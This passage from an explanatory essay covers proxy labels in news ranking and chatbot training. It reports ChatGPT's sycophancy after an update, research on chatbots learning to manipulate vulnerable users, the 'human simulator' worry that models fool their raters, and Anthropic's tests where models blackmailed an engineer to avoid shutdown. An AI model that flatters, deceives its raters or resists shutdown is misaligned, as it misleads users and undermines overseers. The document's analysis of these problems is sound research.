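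OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would let volunteers try some models before launch.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could help, but only if the company measures satisfaction by something other than retention, since users had also returned more often to the flattering version.

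The harm may also include mental health crises. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had such crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and the April update can't account for all of them because it was available for only a few days.

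### Later evidence on user feedback

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would put a heart on a chatbot's message. Users did this for only about 0.1 percent of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and varied its weight. In a live A/B test, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 percent.

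Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell when training gave hearts any weight, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, so the paper's introduction is too generous in saying that training maintained both. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

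Hearts were somewhat correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. But people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts, and the correlation doesn't show that the answers were good.

The *CharacterFlywheel* team judged predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable for direct optimisation. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the label favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common. The team kept the predictions as one of several scores for choosing among candidate answers.

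User feedback can also reward worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on simulated feedback to study how training on such feedback creates an incentive to manipulate or deceive users vulnerable to these tactics. Simulated users may be easier to manipulate than real ones, so the study is better evidence that the incentive exists than of how often it matters in products.

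People do not always prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons to see whether the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

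| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Invalid claims about moral or personal matters |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception, because its voters favoured agreement much more when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim. Who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge seem to matter a great deal.

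A weak average preference for sycophantic answers could still make a chatbot more sycophantic once training selects for high scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original chatbot's highest-scoring answers. The average preference across ordinary pairs of answers doesn't show whether this is the case, just as average click counts don't show which stories reach the top of a front page.

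Some sycophancy comes from the prompt rather than from training labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

Better ratings can bring a reward model closer to its raters, but a more basic problem is that raters sometimes can't tell whether an answer is right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond in an imaginary vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and fake the camera's picture would look perfect to them. But the system must in some sense represent the tampering to predict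 the faked picture, so its developers would like to train it to answer questions about what really happened.

Christiano and colleagues consider training a model to answer questions about what an AI system knows, when the only training examples are questions that people have answered. The model might learn to be a "direct translator", which reports what the system's own model of the world contains, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the same evidence.

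Suppose raters check 1,000 of the news chatbot's statements about the council's finances. They label 950 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and all 50 cite an official-looking report that is out of date. A model that learned which statements are true would disagree with 50 of the labels, so it would have a higher loss than a model that learned to predict the raters, which could match all 1,000. If the raters made no mistakes, the two models would fit the data equally well and would differ only on statements that were too hard for the raters to judge.

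Wen and colleagues appeared to show that training on user ratings can make a chatbot's answers more convincing without making them more correct. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge answers about a long text. After the model was trained on a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 70.2 percent of the answers, up from 46.7 percent. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the study by Wen and colleagues, which is now weak evidence for it.

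Better-informed raters should leave fewer mistakes for a chatbot to copy. With the council's latest accounts and an hour for each statement, they would probably catch the outdated report. Christiano and colleagues agree that extra checks are worthwhile, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that defeat every camera. They want a method that works even in the worst case, which is a demanding standard. Their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

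The truth may also be easier to learn than the judge's mistakes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors. They expect less correction when the errors are systematic, because a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can explain many labels.

Their own remedy is to tell the model during training how unreliable each judge is, then tell it when it is in use that the judge is strict. They tested this on one-digit sums, with rewards that often favoured agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Models trained without these descriptions accepted 47.9 percent of wrong answers, and models trained with them accepted 21.6 percent, though three of the nine training runs still produced sycophantic models. In a second test, they trained models on slanted political writing.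 Describing the slant raised even-handedness from 49.8 to 64.8 percent, but the model had scored 82 percent before this training. The method also requires developers to know how their judges go wrong, which is hardest for questions that nobody can check.

### Written principles and narrow training

Developers can also give judges written principles, so that ratings depend less on what people like. The judge is then often another AI model, which makes the principles cheap to apply. But the principles can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Training a small model with rubrics that stressed these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training it with rubrics that played them down. Randomly chosen values increased such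 agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

AI judges also have weaknesses. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to predict what a person would say next, using an AI judge to score the attempts. The models earned higher scores by writing longer and more explicit replies, but became much worse at predicting what people had actually said. Training directly on the real replies worked better, but that was possible only because the data included the target itself.

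The most encouraging evidence for written principles comes from Anthropic, whose "constitution" sets out how its chatbot, Claude, should behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to correct behaviour that had appeared in fictional dilemmas where a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the test. Examples of a model declining to misbehave lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1 percent. But automated audits of other situations didn't show a matching improvement. The researchers consider training on dilemmas so close to the test risky because it makes the test less able to detect misbehaviour without doing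 much to reduce misbehaviour in general.

Broader training generalised better. In one dataset, users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave advice in line with the constitution. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall result on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

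In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that explaining why an action is right teaches models more than examples alone, but they don't fully understand why some of these methods work.

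The audits are proxies too, since they cover only some situations. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards when its training encourages this. A chatbot that has learned good principles from documents could still learn to flatter people if its developers then rewarded it for thumbs-ups.

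## Better labels and corrections for poor ones

A publisher can collect a better label for newsworthiness than clicks, or keep the clicks and correct for some of their faults. Hospitals could change the label for medical need fairly easily because they already kept health records. The news site has no comparable records of newsworthiness, so somebody has to judge the stories.

### Editors who rate every story

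Editors at Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, rate each news story before publication, and a formula uses the ratings to rank the stories. According to Olle Zachrison, its head of digital news development when the system started in 2020, editors make three judgments. They rate the story's magnitude as "extraordinary" (the story that dominates the day), "large", "standard" or "light". They judge its public service value by factors such as whether it comes from a place the broadcaster rarely covers, whether it includes the voices of people affected, and whether the reporter was on the spot. They also give it a short, standard or long life span, with a short one for traffic problems and a long one for investigations.

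The system turns these judgments into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the story is published. In Zachrison's example, a significant story might begin with 25 points, enough to lead on a normal day. A couple of hours later, a new story with ordinary ratings would overtake it.

The speed of this decay can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose the news site copies the system and takes 2 points off every story each hour. If the council budget story starts with 25 points at 7 a.m., it has 17 left at 11 a.m., and a new story with 18 replaces it at the top. If stories lose only 1 point an hour, the budget story still has 21 and stays on top.

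Editors rate the stories that the system will rank, so no model has to predict anything. Position and clever headlines can't inflate a score the way they inflate clicks, and the remaining errors are the editors' mistakes. At the earlier estimate of a dollar per rating, sixty stories a day would cost the news site about $22,000 a year, a tenth of the price of rating its whole archive. Swedish Radio also saved time, since its staff had been ordering about 40 playlists and web pages by hand.

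One of these showed up early. Zachrison reports that local newsrooms rated most stories "standard", so the formula had little to distinguish them by. If fifty of the site's sixty stories have the same magnitude, their order depends mainly on their age and public service ratings. Perhaps most news really is ordinary. Editors could make finer distinctions if the site asked them which of two stories matters more, but they would have to answer more questions.

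Swedish Radio lets local newsrooms rate their own stories because they know their audiences and because this should reduce any bias towards the capital. Newsrooms also have a reason to rate their own work generously, but the many "standard" ratings suggest that few did.

The ratings changed the journalism itself as well as the order of stories. Zachrison says the system encouraged reporters to get out of the office more. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography based on fieldwork at the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, also found less desk-bound reporting and more creative use of sound to convey place and presence. It concludes that the main effects on the organisation came from the categories, which showed reporters what the broadcaster valued, rather than from the automatic sorting. Managers could also use the ratings data to audit the work continuously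 and intervene.

Like YouTube's creators, these reporters adapted to a measure, but they changed their work in a way their employer wanted. The measure could still reward a style of reporting instead of important news. A reporter who finds a shortfall in the council's budget by reading its accounts at a desk would get little credit for on-the-spot reporting.

The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet uses a simpler scale. Fredric Karén, then its editor-in-chief, says its journalists met in the spring of 2015 to rate the value of various pieces of news from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 percent fall in the stock market 3.5, a proposal by the prime minister for more security cameras in central Stockholm 4.0, and the opening of a Strindberg play 2.5. An algorithm combines this value with an estimate of how long the story will stay relevant. Karén credits the simpler routine with freeing time for investigations,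 and reports that the paper had its second-best financial result ever in 2016. But the paper was also changing other things, and there was no comparison group, so the result can't show what the ratings contributed.

A language model can do the rating more cheaply. YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* describes a project in which European public service newsrooms use a model to score articles from 0 to 5 on cross-border relevance, constructive outlook, diversity of voices and depth of analysis. Editors can see the criteria and change a score, and their corrections help improve the system. The newsrooms were still testing it when they wrote the description, and they give no figures for how often editors agree with the model.

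Such a score is a new proxy for an editor's judgment, which is itself a proxy for value to the public, and the model may give a high score to an article that only sounds analytical. The choice of criteria matters too, since an article on the council's budget would score close to zero for cross-border relevance. Editors won't correct every mistake, because they will probably look most closely at the articles near the top. If the model wrongly gives an article a 1, they may never open it. The newsrooms could find such mistakes by having editors rate a random sample of articles without seeing the model's scores.

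### What readers would say after reflection

Editors' ratings don't measure what readers would value after some thought. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults who use social media clearly distinguished the content that draws engagement from the content an ideal feed would put first. They also considered the feed as a whole, such as its balance of perspectives, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance. Surveying people about one post at a time would miss some of this.

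*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) suggests showing people a summary of the past month's recommendations and their own usage, then asking them to reflect on it and rate how well it matched their goals. The rating would capture regret, which a click can't. But one rating for a month of stories gives little information about which stories were good. If a reader saw 300 stories and rated the month 3 out of 5, the site's operators couldn't tell whether stories about divorces or football had lowered the rating. Vendrov and Nixon suggest that people also use the monthly summary to set their ideal split of time between topics such as politics, sport and entertainment. That split would be easier to act on than a rating, though it wouldn't help the site choose between two political stories.

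Careful answers take time, and few readers will give them. Christiano (2016), in *Optimizing the news feed*, proposed that a platform ask a small number of people for considered judgments and train a model to predict what everyone else would say. The ranking would then use these predicted judgments in place of predicted clicks.

For the news site, this might mean paying 500 readers a week to read a story properly and then say whether it deserved its place. Their answers would remove much of the error caused by impulsive clicks and misleading headlines. But the answers would still differ from those of readers who refused to take part, and readers' judgment of what is worth reading may not match what the public needs to know. The model would also add its own errors, as platforms' rough predictions of survey answers do.

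### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

A model might predict people's considered judgments better if it were also given their first reactions, which are much cheaper to collect. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with two tasks. In one, people judged comparisons such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the other, they could search the web while judging whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true.

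Each person gave a probability three times. For the comparisons, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to revise it and another 180 for a final one. For the political statements, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Volunteers gave 18,577 answers to the comparisons and 7,974 to the political statements.

The algorithms had to predict a person's final answer, whether or not it was correct. To imitate a shortage of good labels, the researchers hid most of the slow answers from the training data. In the most severe version, only about 3 percent of the cases kept their slow answers. The table shows the mean squared error for some of the methods.

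| Method | Comparisons, all slow answers | Comparisons, about 3% | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD, a standard recommender method | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network for recommendation | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
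| Average response, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow answers, the best method's error was 29 percent lower than that of always guessing 50 percent for the comparisons, and 10 percent lower for the political statements. With about 3 percent of the slow answers, the reductions were 19 and 7 percent. Keeping around two-thirds of the improvement looks encouraging, but the results don't show how well a model would have done on those slow answers alone, so it isn't clear how much the quick answers helped.

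Evans and colleagues considered the dataset a poor test of their idea. Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than they had hoped, so an algorithm could learn little about how people change their minds. Differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn from the wording which questions would be hard.

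The regression did well, but it ignores the text of the question and relies on other people's answers, so a front page couldn't use it to score a story that nobody had yet judged. Language models process text far better than they did in 2018, so a repeat of the experiment might get much more from the text. Evans and colleagues recommend collecting more answers from each person, and using tasks that need more thought and questions whose answers give more information than a probability.

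### A few good labels and many poor ones

Another way to use scarce labels is to train models on the plentiful ones first and then learn how their predictions relate to the target. This takes fewer scarce labels because there is much less to learn in the second step.

In the made-up front page from earlier, a story's click propensity was M = 0.3I + 0.6C, where I is its importance and C is the curiosity its headline arouses. Suppose the site also records how many readers finish each story, and that this gives a second score, F = 0.6I + 0.3C. The site can use all 219,000 stories in its archive to train models that predict M and F from the text. It then pays editors to rate 500 stories chosen at random, and finds the weights on F and M that best match the ratings. If the ratings measure importance, those weights are

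newsworthiness = 2.22F − 1.11M

The weight on clicks is negative because when a story gets many clicks relative to its finishing score, the reason is probably curiosity. With these weights, the effects of curiosity cancel. The council budget story has an F of 1.05 and an M of 0.3, which gives 2, its true importance. The footballer's divorce has an F of 0 and an M of 0.9, which gives −1, also correct.

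Five hundred ratings are enough to estimate two weights, though they would be far too few to train a model on the text of articles. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of each weight is about 0.11. At a dollar per rating, the correction costs $500.

This method works only if the two signals respond differently to importance and curiosity. If F were always half of M, no choice of weights could separate the two qualities. The rated stories also have to be a random sample, since a relationship that holds for stories editors chose to rate may not hold for the rest. Any systematic error in the ratings carries over into the result. If reporters learn to write stories that people finish for other reasons, the site has to pay for new ratings.

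### Inferring value from one trusted signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) combines several kinds of behaviour to estimate whether Twitter users valued a notification, without asking anyone for ratings. An algorithm chose the notifications, such as a message that several people had liked a tweet. The model treats whether the user valued the notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, and estimates the probability that the answer is yes from everything the user did.

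To connect behaviour with value, they needed one signal whose meaning they were willing to assume. They called it the anchor and chose the "See less often" button. They assumed that nobody who presses this button valued the notification:

P(V = 1 | pressed the button) = 0

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor. First, a press must carry information about value regardless of the user's other behaviour. Second, no other behaviour in the model can depend on the press, which is plausible because pressing the button is usually the last thing a person does with an item. Third, once someone has pressed the button, whether they clicked or opened the notification must add no information about the item's value. The third assumption holds automatically when the probability that a pressed item has value is set to exactly zero.

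The researchers also drew a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others. People can't retweet something from a notification before they have opened or clicked on it, for example, so an arrow runs from those actions to retweeting. With this diagram, they fitted the model to three days of data in four steps:

1. They set the overall probability of value at one half. This choice mostly rescales the results.
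2. They estimated how often people click or open when they value a notification and when they don't, by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people opened 5 percent of the random notifications and 12 percent of the chosen ones, for instance, they must have opened 19 percent of the ones they valued, since 12 is the average of 5 and 19.
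3. They calculated how often people who don't value a notification press the button, depending on whether they have clicked or opened it.
4. They used the presses to estimate how often each remaining behaviour occurs with and without value.

The last step resembles estimating a population from a sample. Suppose people who open a notification and don't value it press the button 2 percent of the time. If 2 of 1,000 people who retweeted also pressed it, about 100 of the 1,000 didn't value the notification, so there is a 90 percent chance that someone who retweeted valued it. If 12 of 1,000 people who only watched a video pressed it, about 600 didn't value the notification, so the chance for someone who only watched a video is 40 percent.

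The table shows the estimated probability of value after several behaviours. The first version treats all behaviours as independent once value is known. The second includes most of the diagram but omits the link from clicking and opening to the button.

| Behaviour | Independent behaviours | No link to the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the notification | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watch a video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
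| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stay for more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Turn notifications off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second version, a click lowered the estimated probability of value below its starting figure of one half, because people tend to look at a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it, and so often click before pressing the button. Once the model allowed for this, clicks became weak evidence of value and retweets strong evidence. The model also learned combinations that a weighted sum can't represent. Spending a long time in the app was good evidence of value if the notification had brought the person there from their phone's home screen (0.91), but much weaker evidence if they were already in the app (0.64).

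This method costs little per user, and it replaces hand-picked weights with ones that Twitter could re-estimate as users' habits changed. It should remove some of the error from treating every click as a sign of approval. But Milli and colleagues checked only whether the results fitted their expectations. They had added the link to the button after an earlier version gave implausible answers, so the plausible final results are only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. Comparing the estimates with survey answers would be a better test, and they list it among the kinds of evidence to gather.

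The second step also reintroduces engagement. The researchers acknowledge that if the algorithm selected notifications for clicks, people may click on them more without valuing them more. The assumption that nobody ever valued a random notification is extreme.

The high figure for replies is another reason for doubt. Someone who enjoys an angry argument may reply and never press "See less often", so the model would count the argument as valuable. The later audit of Twitter, which Milli also led, found a similar gap between engagement and value for political tweets. The anchor also concerns value to the user rather than newsworthiness, so a reader tired of council news might press the button on the budget story however important it is.

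### What platforms add to engagement

Large platforms already use many signals besides engagement. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who both worked on the workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Stray said probably no big platform had ranked by engagement alone since 2014 or 2015. Google pays people to rate search results using a 200-page guide. YouTube predicts whether viewers would call a video sensationalistic or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

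Many of these predictions come from surveys about single items, which is close to what Christiano proposed. A platform can use the same technology to predict an answer as to predict a click, but it can choose the question. Facebook tried a particularly broad one. Roddy Lindsay, the founder of a health technology company, quotes a New York Times report that Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Widely seen posts were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and demoted them.

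That question is closer to newsworthiness than whether someone liked a post, because it also concerns other people. But it invites political answers, since supporters of the mayor may think a story about the failed budget is bad for the world. According to an excerpt of the same report, *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, the experiments made the company's trade-offs clearer.

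Simple negative feedback is easier to collect than survey answers. Stray said that most platform controls are used by only 1 or 2 percent of users, but that people use the small X on Facebook and Instagram posts quite a bit more. He said there is good evidence that pressing it correlates strongly with what people would say if asked about the post. This gives some support to Milli and colleagues' choice of anchor.

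Platforms can also look at who engages. Stray said that quality often rises with the diversity of the people who respond to a post, so an article that both Democrats and Republicans like is probably better than one that only one side likes. This could limit the influence of a small, angry group. But one side may dislike a true and important story, and a ranking that requires broad approval would push it down the page.

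The evidence on usage mostly favours adding such signals. In Facebook's 2019 "Minimum Integrity Holdout" experiment, described earlier, people eventually became less active after the company removed quality measures such as predictions of clickbait and authoritativeness. Stray argued that many companies don't know that quality can improve retention, because firms keep their results secret and smaller ones can't run such long tests. Iyer, who used to work at Meta, said it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit in two years.

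These results probably overstate the benefits of quality signals somewhat. Facebook had already chosen which measures to keep, and it probably dropped those that reduced usage the most. The experiment therefore shows that the remaining measures helped as a group, but not that any improvement in quality would make up for the usage it lost. Iyer also said that engagement still dominates the rankings, so platforms' experience is better evidence about supplementing that label than about replacing it.

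Replacing clicks entirely with surveys could cause new problems. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* warns that optimising only for survey responses is "likely to fail in predictable ways" and recommends combining them with other research on users. Publishers would probably start writing for the survey. If the news site asked readers which stories felt important, its reporters could learn to make a minor planning dispute sound like a crisis.

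### Restricting what the model can use

When a better label isn't available, developers can keep the old one and limit the features. Isley and colleagues tried this with the master's applications described earlier, where they had added a bias against women to real admissions scores. They worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items that officers consider important, on topics such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. A language model then scored every application on every item, and these scores replaced the general numerical summaries of the text as features.

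The rubric scores revealed much less about gender than the general summaries did. A model predicting gender from the scores had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.81 for the summaries, even after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the summaries. Models trained on the rubric scores made almost the same prediction whether an application appeared to come from a man or a woman, however biased the labels were.

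In a hypothetical programme that admitted the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predictions, models trained on the general summaries admitted almost no women when the labels were most biased. Models trained on the rubric admitted the most gender-balanced classes of all the methods tested, and those classes also had the highest original scores.

A model with both kinds of features predicted the biased labels better than the rubric model did but predicted the original scores worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' work on extra features would suggest. Officers base their scores almost entirely on what the rubric covers, so once a model has the rubric scores, the rest of the text adds little information about merit but a lot about gender. The extra text therefore mainly helps the model learn the bias.

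This test favoured the rubric in one respect, because the researchers treated the officers' scores as the truth and the same admissions office had helped write the rubric. The method's success therefore shows that it can recover the officers' judgments from corrupted labels, but does not show that those judgments were right.

A rubric also can't correct bias in the features it includes. In another simulation, the researchers made the labels favour applicants with degrees in economics, business and engineering. The rubric models still treated male and female versions of an application alike, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because the rubric included degree subject.

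For the front page, editors might choose items such as how many residents a story affects, how much public money is involved and whether the information is new. A model trained on clicks could then no longer score a headline higher for withholding the answer. But if editors added an item for well-known people, the model would still learn to overrate celebrity stories. The main drawback is the expert time required. Isley and colleagues reviewed guidelines, watched officers at work and took part in committee discussions, then checked cases where the language model's output differed from people's judgments.

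### Adjusting the ranking afterwards

A publisher can also leave the label, features and model alone and change only the output. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, did this with data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. Their method multiplies each article's predicted probability by a factor for its category, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

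new score ∝ predicted probability × (target share of category / current share of category)

Suppose politics makes up 10 percent of what the news site's model recommends and celebrity news 40 percent, but editors want 30 and 20 percent. The factor is 3 for politics and one half for celebrity news. If the model gives the council budget story a score of 0.03 and the divorce story 0.09, their new scores are 0.09 and 0.045 before rescaling, and the budget story moves ahead. Editors who want a smaller change can use another setting to mix the old and new scores.

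Kruse and colleagues tried two targets for the mix of categories in each user's ten recommendations. One gave every category an equal share, and the other copied the mix in the editor-curated lists of articles available to users. They used the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far the recommendations were from the target.

When the system picked the ten highest-scoring articles, the new method's best setting reduced the divergence from the editorial target only from 3.80 to 3.42. CaliRec, an older method that builds each list one article at a time to match the target, reached 0.50. But the new method aims for the right mix across the whole audience, not for each reader. Across everyone's recommendations combined, it came closer than CaliRec to the editorial mix, while CaliRec came closer to equal shares.

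Moving towards the editorial mix slightly improved the AUC of both methods' click predictions, while moving towards equal shares generally lowered it. Depending on the target it chooses, a publisher might therefore be able to correct some imbalances without losing many clicks.

The adjustment needs no new labels or retraining, only a decision about how much of each category to show. It corrects a click model's tendency to recommend too much of one category, but it leaves the order within each category unchanged. A story about two councillors shouting at each other will still rank above one about the budget they were arguing over if the model predicts it will get more clicks. Fixed shares can also be wrong on days with little political news or a great deal of it.

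The Danish test used past data, so it doesn't show how readers would respond to the new mix. Kruse and colleagues call for live trials that follow engagement and diversity over a longer period. Those trials would also need independent ratings of the stories' newsworthiness.
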